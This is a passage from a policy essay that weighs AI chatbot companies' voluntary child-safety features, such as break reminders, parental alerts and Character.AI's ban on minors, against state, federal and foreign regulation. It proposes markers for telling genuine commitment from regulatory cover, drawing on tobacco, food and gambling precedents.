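The parents are no worse off than if they had campaigned and won, because they would have gained $10 million and spent $4 million, leaving them with the same $6 million. The company gains if its own measure costs less than obeying the law would. But this assumes that parents know what the measure is worth. If they think a break reminder is worth $6 million when it is worth $1 million, they don't campaign, and they end up $5 million worse off than if they had campaigned and won.

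The model also implies that companies will do more when campaigning becomes cheaper. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in the chemical industry. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their toxic releases when membership increased. Character.AI's move from an hourly notice to a ban on open-ended chat for minors fits this pattern, though the company may also have learned more about the harm in the meantime.

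### Broad but shallow programmes

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether voluntary measures reduce support for regulation. Participants said how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then read about a voluntary programme and answered again (Malhotra 2019).

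The programmes varied in how much recycled content companies promised in their containers (70% or 30%) and in how many companies in the industry took part (all or half). Even modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company joined.

The researchers used the answers to simulate political contests. Without any voluntary programme, supporters of regulation won 68% of the time. A broad but shallow programme cut this to 16%, and a broad and deep one cut it to 4%.

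These numbers give an industry little financial reason to choose a deep programme over a shallow one. Suppose a strict law would cost it $100 million, a shallow programme $10 million and a deep one $40 million, and treat the simulated shares as the chance of a law. Doing nothing carries a 68% chance of a law, for an expected cost of $68 million. The shallow programme cuts that chance to 16%, for an expected total of $26 million, and the deep one cuts it to 4%, for a total of $44 million. An industry that cared only about money would choose the deep programme only if it cost less than $12 million more than the shallow one.

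People answering a survey about recycled plastic aren't deciding anything about their own children, and they may change their answers partly because it's so obvious that they're expected to. The experiments also told participants exactly how much companies would do, which parents choosing a chatbot rarely know. But the results are a reason to be careful about break reminders in particular, because every chatbot company could add them cheaply.

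### The American sequence

Lawmakers soon regulated chatbots despite companies' voluntary features. In May 2025, before OpenAI introduced break reminders, New York passed the first American law specifically on AI companions as part of its state budget.

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC wanted to know what they had done to limit harm to children, warn parents and test chatbots that act as companions. Such orders let the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

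California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the staff of a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills proposed in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Several states modelled their bills on California's.

Congress has been slower. The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. The SAFE BOTs Act contains the same reminder but would stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers. The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions altogether. None of these bills had become law by August 2026.

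In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation*. The order made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for this reason. This may help explain why many of the new laws protect minors better than lonely young adults.

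State officials have also sued AI companies under laws that don't mention chatbots. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character, "Emilie", that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Florida sued OpenAI the next month, alleging that its marketing led people to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise.

In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands concern safety incidents and consumer protection in general, so they are separate from the 2025 inquiry into companions.

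### Rules in Europe, Australia and China

The European Union regulates chatbots mainly through its general AI Act. The act requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Since February 2025 it has also banned AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban could in principle apply to a companion chatbot that urges users not to leave, but a regulator would have to show significant harm, and keeping someone chatting for an extra minute is unlikely to meet that standard.

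Australia combines self-regulation with law. Industry associations drafted codes on harmful material, and the eSafety Commissioner registered them in September 2025, which made them enforceable. The codes cover companion chatbots and took effect in March 2026. The companies therefore had a large part in writing the rules, as they did in Britain's Responsibility Deal, but they risk a fine if they ignore them.

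China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The rules would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an hour sooner than in California.

### What became a duty

The table compares companies' voluntary features with the laws of New York and California.

| Feature | Voluntary version | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Character.AI's notice after an hour; OpenAI's reminders | California: every three hours, for known minors |
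| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Google's periodic reminders for users under 18 | New York: at least every three hours, for all users; California: for known minors |
| Crisis referral | Offered by most large chatbot companies | Both states: companies must have a way to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
| No sexually explicit chat with minors | OpenAI's and Meta's rules for teenagers | California: for known minors |
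| Parental alert | OpenAI and Meta | Neither state |
| No open-ended companion chat for minors | Character.AI | Neither state |

California's mandatory break reminder is less strict than Character.AI's hourly notice, so it did not require the more careful companies to improve. The requirement still has value, because Character.AI could have dropped its notice at any time and other companies had none.

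New York went further in one respect by covering adults, who had few of the protections that companies gave teenagers. Some later state bills also go beyond common practice, and JCOTS finds that many would restrict unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors. These rules could apply to the "streaks" that unlock clothing for xAI's companions, or to characters that beg users to stay.

JCOTS does not include parental alerts among the provisions it describes as common. Lawmakers have mostly required measures that a company can take without knowing who a child's parents are. Such laws are easier to obey, but they let companies decide whether anyone outside the chat learns of a crisis.

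California's protections for minors also depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor, so age prediction adds to a company's duties by making the rules apply to every teenager it identifies. OpenAI's decision to use it is therefore somewhat better evidence of commitment, though lawsuits also gave the company a strong motive.

### Who chats for three hours?

Few teenagers will ever see a reminder that appears after three hours. Their ChatGPT use averages under 15 minutes a day, so even if they did it all in three-hour sittings, they would have at most one every 12 days.

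People use companion apps for longer, but the three-hour reminder interval is long even for these apps. A typical Character.AI user who did their daily two hours in one sitting would finish an hour before the reminder was due.

A rough model shows how much the interval between reminders matters. Suppose chats end at a steady rate and last 30 minutes on average. The share that reaches *t* minutes is then *e*^(−*t*/30), so about 37% of chats would last at least half an hour, 1.8% at least two hours and 0.25% at least three. JCOTS recommends a reminder every two hours for all users. Here, that would reach about seven times as many chats as California's three-hour rule, but still very few.

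People who chat for three hours may be the ones who most need a pause, so a reminder that rarely appears may still reach the right users. But they may also be the least likely to follow it, and even TikTok's one-hour prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. A user who discloses a suicide plan ten minutes into a conversation needs a crisis referral, which a timer can't provide.

Lawmakers could choose a shorter interval. The two bills that Virginia's legislature sent to JCOTS for study would have required a notice every 30 minutes saying that the chatbot isn't human. A student working on a history essay for three hours would see the notice six times and would probably stop reading it.

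### Telling lonely people what they already know

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that frequent notices may also do harm. UW-Milwaukee summarised the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Studies of people in relationships with chatbots find that they become attached even though they already know the chatbot isn't human. This casts doubt on lawmakers' assumption that people will become less attached if they remember it.

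The two researchers go further and suggest that the reminders could strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them at school, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. Isolated people could also feel worse when reminded that their only source of support isn't a person. In an interview for *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo warned that in extreme cases a vulnerable user might think of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot. New York's required wording makes this worry more concrete, because companions must tell users they are "unable to feel human emotion".

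The best-supported claim is that reminding users a chatbot isn't human doesn't prevent attachment. The claim that reminders increase attachment is weaker, because it isn't obvious why users who already know this would confide more after hearing it again. The claim that reminders cause distress is more plausible, since a sad fact that someone already knows can still hurt when it is brought up at a bad moment. But this claim rests on research about how people feel about their chatbot companions, and its most alarming version relies partly on the final message of one young person who died. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't report an experiment on the reminders themselves, and they call for research on wording and timing rather than an end to all reminders.

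A company could run that research by randomly varying the notice and asking users how they felt afterwards. Detecting rare harm would require a very large trial. If a notice caused a crisis for one user in 100,000, a study of 10,000 people would most likely find no cases. ChatGPT has enough users for such a trial, but a law that fixes the notice's wording and interval makes it harder to run. The company can't withhold a compulsory notice from a comparison group, though researchers could still compare users in states with and without the rule.

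The criticism applies less to break reminders. A user may not have noticed that she has been chatting for three hours, and telling her so doesn't belittle the conversation. California combined the two messages, but a lawmaker could easily require only the one about time.

### Companies at the drafting table

A company that can't prevent a law can still try to influence what it requires. SB 243 began with substantial support from advocacy groups. According to JCOTS, many of them withdrew their support after legislators made changes the industry had asked for, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

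On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. Common Sense Media, which had backed the stricter bill, and OpenAI then put forward rival proposals for a public vote, and in January 2026 they agreed on a joint one. California's legislature generally can't amend a law passed by voters without their approval. Such a law would be a much firmer commitment than a blog post, but it could also make any terms OpenAI had negotiated for itself hard to tighten later.

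Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills introduced in 2026 in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots that are part of another service. The bills also limited who could sue, and the strictest limits left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general. They also narrowed when a company had to treat someone as a minor. Arizona's rules for children, for example, covered only account holders.

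The exemption for built-in chatbots might cover Meta's assistant inside Instagram and Google's AI answers in Search, which parents can't switch off. A law with this exemption could apply to a small companion app but not to the chatbot that a 13-year-old comes across while messaging friends.

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't show who wrote the bills, and states often copy one another. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see".

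Some of the industry's objections have merit. Bagchi argued that even Hawaii's narrowed rule, which applied when a company was reasonably certain that a user was a minor, could push companies to check everyone's age or collect more data about their behavior. The concern about data collection is justified, since OpenAI's age prediction does use information about when and how people chat. Letting anyone sue can also produce frivolous cases. But JCOTS notes that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce such laws, so if nobody else can sue, a company may reasonably expect to get away with a breach.

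One of the Virginia bills would have allowed civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, so a year-long violation could cost $18.25 million. In the invented example from the first section, a company gained $4 million by quietly relaxing a limit. If the state noticed one breach in four, the expected penalty would be about $4.6 million, just enough to deter the company. If it noticed one in ten, the expected penalty would be only $1.8 million. The bill would also have let harmed individuals sue, which would have made breaches more likely to be noticed.

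In August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were also pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). But Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes that federal law require notices that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards for minors, and make chatbots respond to questions about self-harm by pausing and directing users to help.

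These duties would be useful, and a ban on gamified rewards would probably do more than a three-hour reminder. They would also require fairly little change from Google, which already tells minors that its chatbot isn't human and prevents it from acting as their companion. A company that supports a rule it already follows gives up little and may place a real burden on rivals, but that is no reason to reject the rule.

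### The case against broad mandates

The best argument for restraint is that lawmakers may require the wrong things. Ambrose (2026) argues this in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. She accepts that recent suicides and acts of violence show a need for effective rules, but thinks legislators are copying measures that didn't work for social media. She also thinks the nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork that is hard to comply with and protects few children. She opposes compulsory age checks for all users, bans for minors and time limits set by law.

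Ambrose instead wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer a "child flag". A parent could switch it on when setting up a device, and it would signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. She also favours better parental controls, clear standards for AI that offers professional services, and rules on conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts.

The evidence supports part of this. Requiring reminders every three hours looks like a poor use of a law, and most Australian children with social media accounts kept them or opened new ones after the ban. The child flag would also solve a problem for parents, who could set it once per device instead of learning every app's controls. But it would be off by default, and few parents would probably turn it on, as with other optional protections. Requiring parents to answer a question about the flag during standard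 setup would probably help more than encouraging them to find it.

Her argument against time limits is harder to accept as a general rule. Self-set limits worked in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. That result would support a law requiring companies to offer a limit that users can't instantly dismiss, though it doesn't justify imposing a limit on everyone.

### The case for a duty of care

A law can also make companies responsible for preventing harm without listing the features their products must have. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. The companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for such harm and publish the results. The advocacy group argues that companies can quietly withdraw voluntary features that no longer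 suit their business, and that if only some companies adopt safeguards, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer of them.

A duty of care would cover failures that no timer can prevent. If a company's tests showed that its chatbot gave detailed answers about self-harm whenever a user opened a new chat, the company would have to act even if no legislator had thought of that problem. The duty would also be harder to satisfy with a token feature, because a court could ask whether the feature worked.

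The group says OpenAI could probably have caught ChatGPT for Teens' failures to refer users to crisis services if a law had required risk assessments. OpenAI already tests its models' answers on self-harm, so the assessment alone might have added little. The requirement to fix any problems it found and publish results that outsiders could check would have been the bigger change.

The weakness of such a duty is that "reasonable precautions" is vague. JCOTS similarly complains that existing state laws use terms such as "reasonable efforts" without assigning any technical agency to explain them. Companies might learn what the duty means only after years of lawsuits. A cautious company might also make its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness at all, which would fail the teenagers who have nobody else to tell.

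A duty enforced only through damages would also do little to restrain a company with as few assets as Character.AI. For such a company, testing before release matters more than the threat of a verdict afterwards. A sensible law could therefore combine a general duty with a few precise requirements, such as a standard public test of crisis referrals that every company must run.

JCOTS recommends something close to this. Its proposal would require crisis protocols, an easy way to leave a chat, protective defaults for minors and reports of serious incidents to state agencies. JCOTS admits there is little evidence yet that particular design features cause harm across the population, so it wants the data reviewed after one year. That review is a good answer to the complaint that lawmakers are guessing, provided they are willing to drop a rule that turns out to be useless.

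### How long the rules took

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper, concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The table shows the time in each industry between an early voluntary measure and a binding rule on the same general subject.

| Industry | Early voluntary measure | First binding rule afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
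| Cigarettes, US | Frank Statement, 1954 | Health warning on packets, 1966 | 12 years |
| Chemicals, US | Responsible Care, 1988 | Laws already covered 13% of its activities | None |
| Violent video games, US | ESRB ratings, 1994 | No federal law on sales | 32 years so far |
| Salt in food, Britain | Targets, 2006 | No compulsory limits | 20 years so far |
| Sugar in soft drinks, Britain | Responsibility Deal, 2011 | Soft drinks levy, 2018 | 7 years |
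| Betting machines, Britain | Bookmakers' code, 2014 | Compulsory choice about limits, 2015 | Under 18 months |
| Social media | TikTok's one-hour prompt, 2023 | Australia's minimum age, 2025 | Under 3 years |
| Chatbots, US | Snap's switch for parents to disable its chatbot, 2024 | New York's companion law, in force November 2025 | Under 2 years |

Regulators acted relatively quickly on chatbots, which suggests that voluntary features did not pre-empt regulation altogether. One likely reason is that lawmakers had social media companies' recent failure in mind when chatbot companies made similar promises. JCOTS argues that the social media companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and that waiting for conclusive evidence delayed a response.

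But the table can't show how long self-regulation generally lasts, because the delays depend heavily on which rule one counts. For cigarettes, the delay is 12 years to the first health warning, 17 to the ban on broadcast advertising and 56 to the ban on the word "light". For betting machines, it is five years if one counts the £2 stake limit, which did much more than a compulsory question. The delay also depends on the starting point. Counting from OpenAI's break reminders, it is only five months to California's law, which took effect in January 2026.

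Averages would also be misleading. The five completed waits average about five years. Adding the two industries still waiting, as if their rules arrived today, raises the average to about 11 years, which is still too low because those waits haven't ended. The sample is also biased. Industries attract researchers and reporters when something goes wrong, so a voluntary measure that quietly solved a problem is less likely to appear in a table like this.

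A long delay before regulation does not show that a voluntary measure caused the delay. American game retailers avoided a federal law partly because courts protected violent games as free speech. A short delay can be just as hard to interpret. New York's law arrived quickly, but a companion app can meet its reminder requirement with a message every three hours that most users will never see.

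## Markers that separate commitment from cover

New York's law will leave most of chatbot companies' promises voluntary, so outsiders still need ways to judge those promises. Researchers studying food companies and factory pollution have worked on the same problem.

### Two earlier tests

In *The Food Industry and Self-Regulation* (2010), an article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Sharma, Teret and Brownell proposed standards for food companies that want to regulate themselves. Independent scientists and health organisations should help write the codes, and no party should have a disproportionate vote. Companies should set benchmarks in advance and report publicly on whether they met them. Groups that the industry doesn't fund should evaluate the results, and outsiders should have a way to object.

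Britain's Responsibility Deal, which began a year later, would have failed several of these standards, because industry dominated its main steering group and companies reported their own progress.

In *The role and challenges of the food industry in addressing chronic disease*, PepsiCo accepted that several of the suggestions had merit and that companies needed better codes for lobbying. But Brownell soon lost faith in cooperation, and in *Thinking Forward* (2012) called working with the food industry "a trap" and urged governments to regulate it. A *BMJ* editorial, *Sugar, salt, and the limits of self regulation in the food industry*, similarly states that voluntary agreements have repeatedly been shown to be ineffective. That is too sweeping, since British salt intake fell under voluntary targets before 2011 and makers of packaged milk drinks cut added sugar by almost 30%.

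The standards are recommendations, and Sharma and colleagues did not test statistically whether codes that met them worked better. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) came closer, using 1993–2003 data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Facilities that used this policy were in effect promising to police themselves, and Short and Toffel examined which of them then complied better with the law.

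Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

Factories that volunteer without a threat may be better run, so the study doesn't prove that threats weaken promises. It also concerns an industry with inspectors, and chatbot companies mostly have none. But it suggests looking at who watches a company after it makes a promise, as well as why it made the promise.

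### Lost use or revenue

Accepting a real loss to protect users suggests commitment, because a company interested only in its reputation would usually avoid that loss. Outsiders can look for the loss in audience estimates, financial filings and, best of all, trials with a comparison group.

One marker of commitment is a company's willingness to accept lower use or sales. TikTok is the clearest counterexample, because it allegedly planned to revisit its one-hour prompt if use fell by more than 10%. Philip Morris's spending on youth prevention doesn't show this willingness either, since a company can buy advertisements without giving up any sales.

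Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the best example of commitment among chatbots, but the company's loss from the ban is hard to measure. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026, although the company began restricting minors in October 2025. The company had only just started selling ads, so this growth could easily have hidden a loss from the ban. Rijo also points out that it is unclear from the declaration whether the company counted its 12 million monthly users before or after the restriction. This makes the apparent fall from 20 million weaker evidence of a sacrifice than it looks.

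A wellbeing feature may be a real commitment even if it loses the company no money. American game shops lost few sales when they began refusing children, yet they kept their promise.

### Protection that users can't tap away

Anyone can open a new account to check whether a protection is on by default and count the steps needed to get past it. Both matter, because hardly any players used the bookmakers' optional limits, and TikTok switched its prompt on for every teenager but let them get past it with a passcode.

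The content filter in ChatGPT for Teens does better on this marker because, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, the "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default and teenagers can't turn it off. Reformulated food is an even stronger case, because people don't have to choose less sugar each time they eat a yogurt.

Allcott and colleagues' experiment counts against strictly requiring that wellbeing features be on by default. Participants chose their own time limits, and most kept them. A company that offers every new user an optional limit, and makes it hard to undo on impulse, may be doing more than one that turns on a weak reminder for everybody.

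### The company's own measure of success

A company that wants to reduce harm needs a way to tell whether it has. If its staff judge a wellbeing feature only by press coverage, they have no reason to notice if it doesn't work. Philip Morris judged its youth programme partly by the defeat of bills, and TikTok allegedly judged its prompt partly by press coverage, neither of which measures whether young people benefited.

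These cases support the marker, but outsiders can rarely observe it. Philip Morris's and TikTok's documents became public only because of litigation. There are no comparable files from companies whose features worked, so we can't tell how unusual the bad goals were. Staff at companies whose features worked may also write embarrassing memos about publicity.

OpenAI's reported goal of raising daily users by 5% applied to ChatGPT as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the company had a separate goal for parental alerts. A company could make this marker easier to observe by announcing, before a launch, which result would make it redesign the feature. For a break reminder, that result could be a fall of less than five minutes in daily use among teenagers who often chat late at night.

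### Results that embarrass the company

Readers of a company's report can check whether it gives the number of people eligible for a feature, the number who received it and what happened to a comparison group. They can also check whether the company reports the same measure the following year. After a year, the Responsibility Deal stopped asking signatories of its alcohol labelling pledge for numbers. OpenAI has not said what share of teenagers have a linked parent.

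Some companies have published unflattering numbers, including OpenAI on suicidal users and Anthropic on sycophancy. This is good evidence that staff are looking for problems, but weaker evidence that they have fixed them. For example, the bookmaking industry paid for a study of its code, and the study found no effect.

A high compliance rate can also mislead. The Global Food Research Program's *Industry Self-regulation* (2020), a factsheet on food companies' pledges, notes that companies report high compliance with weak pledges. If a chatbot company promises to show a reminder after six hours and does so 99% of the time, readers should pay more attention to the six-hour threshold than to the compliance rate.

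### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can test some chatbot features without needing the company's permission, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT for Teens. The FTC tested shops in the same way when it sent children in to buy violent games.

Other features are much harder to test without the company's help. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a very low count, but two in 450 isn't a detection rate, because some of the prompts may not have warranted an alert and a parent needs only one alert for a conversation with 20 worrying messages. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving testers a log of when its software flagged each account and what the human reviewers decided.

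How testers are funded and overseen also matters. *Benchmarking Food and Beverage Companies on Obesity Prevention and Nutrition Policies*, an evaluation of an Australian project that scored food companies, recommends independent funding and an independent steering committee. By that standard, the institute's funding from companies it tests is a weakness.

Responsible Care is the main case against relying on outside checks. It had public emissions data and, later, independent audits of its management systems, but researchers found no reduction in pollution they could attribute to it. An outside test is useful only if it covers what the company promised to change and someone then acts on the result.

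### Penalties and reversals

Outsiders can judge whether a promise is hard to break by reading contracts, settlements and court orders, and then counting how often anyone has paid a penalty. Written penalties can be almost meaningless, as they were in Philip Morris's programme for shops and in Responsible Care.

Meta's pause on teenagers' access to AI characters is voluntary, so the company can end it whenever it likes. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to sweeping changes to protect children on its platforms. It made that agreement with states that can take it to court, so breaking this obligation would be much riskier than ending the pause.

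Formal penalties aren't always necessary, since bad publicity and the threat of regulation seem to have been enough for game shops.

### What the company tells lawmakers

Lobbying records, testimony and the positions of trade groups can show whether a company privately supports its public promises. *Part of the Solution*, a study of food companies' political strategies, describes self-regulation as a key part of the industry's effort to present itself as helping to solve obesity. The Tobacco Institute went further and used its programme for shops to argue that federal advertising limits were unnecessary.

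Opposition to a law is poor evidence of bad faith. A company may oppose a law because it thinks the law would force it to collect everyone's identity documents. Opposition to a rule that would require only what the company claims to do already is better evidence, because complying should require little change.

Even this narrower version of the marker has a serious exception. American game retailers fought state laws against selling violent games to minors on constitutional grounds, while they themselves were refusing such sales much more often than before. Supporting a rule doesn't prove sincerity either, since Carlsberg Britvic and Danone may back compulsory reporting of healthy food sales partly because it suits them.

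### Timing is weak evidence

Timing is the easiest marker to observe, because launch dates, lawsuits and hearings are all public, but it is also easy to overuse. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, and Meta paused its AI characters days before a trial. The timing alone doesn't show that either measure was cover.

The trouble is that voluntary measures usually come under pressure, whether or not they are any good. *Healthy people and healthy profits*, a paper on companies and chronic disease, notes that self-regulation is often a response to a threat of public regulation. Suppose 95% of measures that are cover follow a lawsuit, hearing or threatened law, and so do 80% of measures that are real commitments. (These percentages are invented.) Someone who starts out undecided and learns that a measure followed a lawsuit should put the probability of cover at

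0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

That is barely better than chance. A measure adopted without pressure is much more informative. With the same numbers, only 5% of cover measures and 20% of commitments come without pressure, so the probability of commitment rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. Short and Toffel's finding about promises made without an explicit threat fits this pattern, but it doesn't mean that promises made under threat usually fail.

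Some of the best results in other industries came under threat of a law or tax, including shops refusing to sell violent games to children, the British salt reductions and the sugar cuts in milk drinks.

*Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* argues that the threat of a law makes companies more willing to comply with a voluntary code, because they want to avoid the law. Such a threat can therefore improve a company's behaviour while making its motives harder to judge.

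Improvements a company makes after legal and political pressure falls give outsiders better evidence of commitment than a feature's launch date. An example would be OpenAI improving its parental alerts after the Raines' case is over and legislators have turned to other issues.

### The markers and the cases together

The table applies the markers to eight measures. A dash means that the marker doesn't fit the case.

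| Measure | Lost use or revenue | Default and hard to dismiss | Internal goal tied to harm | Results published | Outsiders can test it | Penalty or hard to reverse | Consistent lobbying | Followed a threat | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris's youth campaigns | no | – | no | reach only | yes | no | no | yes | little sign of less smoking |
| Responsible Care | unknown | – | no | emissions, by law | yes | no | unknown | yes | no cut in pollution found |
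| Age checks for violent games | little | yes | partly | by the FTC | yes | publicity | no | yes | sales to children 85% → 13% |
| British salt targets, 2006 | unknown | yes | unknown | by an agency | yes | threat of a law | unknown | yes | intake fell, short of the goal |
| Bookmakers' code | none found | partly | unknown | yes | yes | unknown | unknown | unknown | none found |
| TikTok's one-hour prompt | very little | partly | no | no | no | no | unknown | yes | 1.5 minutes less a day |
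| OpenAI's parental alerts | unknown | partly | unknown | no | partly | no | mixed | yes | unknown |
| Meta's pause on AI characters | unknown | yes | unknown | unknown | yes | no | unknown | yes | unknown |

Seven of the eight measures followed a threat, including the two with the best results, the game and salt programmes. Timing therefore doesn't separate good from bad among these measures. Both programmes also protected people who took no action themselves, and a public agency kept measuring the results. That combination looks promising, but the changes were also fairly cheap for companies, at least at first.

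The many unknowns are a finding too. Outsiders know the least about internal goals and lobbying, and they don't know the effect of either chatbot measure.

### Scoring a reminder and a ban

This worked example compares OpenAI's break reminder for teenagers with Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors to show how much an outsider can learn from the markers. A measure scores 2 for each marker that is clearly present, 1 for each that is partly present and 0 for each that seems absent. A marker whose presence is unknown could score anything from 0 to 2. The scoring excludes timing because it is very weak evidence.

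| Marker | OpenAI's break reminder | Character.AI's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lost use or revenue | Unknown: no comparison with chats without a reminder | 1: turned users away, but may have saved money |
| Default and hard to dismiss | 1: appears automatically, but a tap dismisses it | 2: covers everyone the company identifies as a minor |
| Internal goal tied to harm | Unknown | Unknown |
| Results published | 1: share who stopped within five minutes, with no comparison | 0: most figures emerged through lawsuits and the bankruptcy |
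| Outsiders can test it | 1: they can see the reminder but not how teenagers respond | 2: they can check whether a minor gets in |
| Penalty or hard to reverse | 0: OpenAI can withdraw whatever the law doesn't require | 0: a new owner could end it |
| Consistent lobbying | 1: mixed record on state laws | Unknown |
| Total out of 14 | 4 to 8 | 5 to 9 |

The wording of OpenAI's promise also makes it hard to break. The institute quotes an introductory screen telling teenagers that ChatGPT "may remind you to take a break when helpful". An outsider can't show that OpenAI failed to send a reminder it should have sent, because "may" and "when helpful" leave the decision to the company.

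The ranges for the pop-up reminder and the ban overlap almost completely, which is surprising for two such different measures. The ban does better on the markers that require the most sacrifice from a company, but a simple total gives a published statistic the same weight as turning away a tenth of all users. If lost use and default protection count double, the reminder scores 5 to 11 out of 18 and the ban 8 to 12. This weighting seems more accurate, but someone who cared most about published results could choose different weights and get a different answer.

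The scores also depend on disputed facts. Kentucky alleges that children could get round the ban by entering a false birth date. If this was easy, the ban arguably deserves a score of 1 on being hard to dismiss, and its original range becomes 4 to 8, the same as the reminder's.

New evidence could separate the two measures' scores. A randomised trial of the reminder would settle its score for lost use. If a judge makes the ban a condition of Character.AI's sale, the ban's score for being hard to reverse will rise to 2, but the increase will reflect the court's commitment more than the company's.

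A total score is therefore a poor way to rank companies. The scoring is more useful as a list of questions for journalists or regulators to ask, starting with the unknowns.

### Reasons to distrust the markers

Eight cases are far too few to establish which markers matter. Eight yes-or-no markers can combine in 256 ways, so almost any theory will fit a handful of examples. The eight cases are also less likely to include measures that worked without attracting attention.

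The available evidence also depends on who could collect it. A rival campaign paid for some of the research on Philip Morris's advertisements. TikTok's goals are public because a redaction failed, and another company's worse goals may still be sealed. An outsider who treats "unknown" as "no" will judge unstudied companies too harshly, but ignoring the unknowns will reward secrecy.

Companies can learn to display the markers. Suppose 60% of committed companies and 20% of the others publish figures on their wellbeing features. Publication is then three times as common among committed companies, which makes it useful evidence. Once journalists start praising publication, the share among the others might rise to 50%, and publication would then be weak evidence of commitment. Markers that are expensive to imitate should stay useful longer, because a company that doesn't care about its users would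 have to lose money to display them. Publishing one flattering statistic or appointing a council is much easier than accepting a lasting fall in use.

Expensive measures can still hurt people. A strict time limit might cut off a teenager in the middle of a crisis, and a ban might send a lonely one to an app with no crisis referrals. Suppose 1,000 minors lose access to a chatbot that handles 80% of crises acceptably, and 400 of them move to one that handles 30%. If one in 100 of those 400 later has a crisis in a chat, the move leads to two more badly handled crises. The ban could still be worthwhile if it prevents more than two crises among all 1,000, but its cost to the company doesn't show whether it does. Anyone who credits a company for accepting that cost should also check where its users went.
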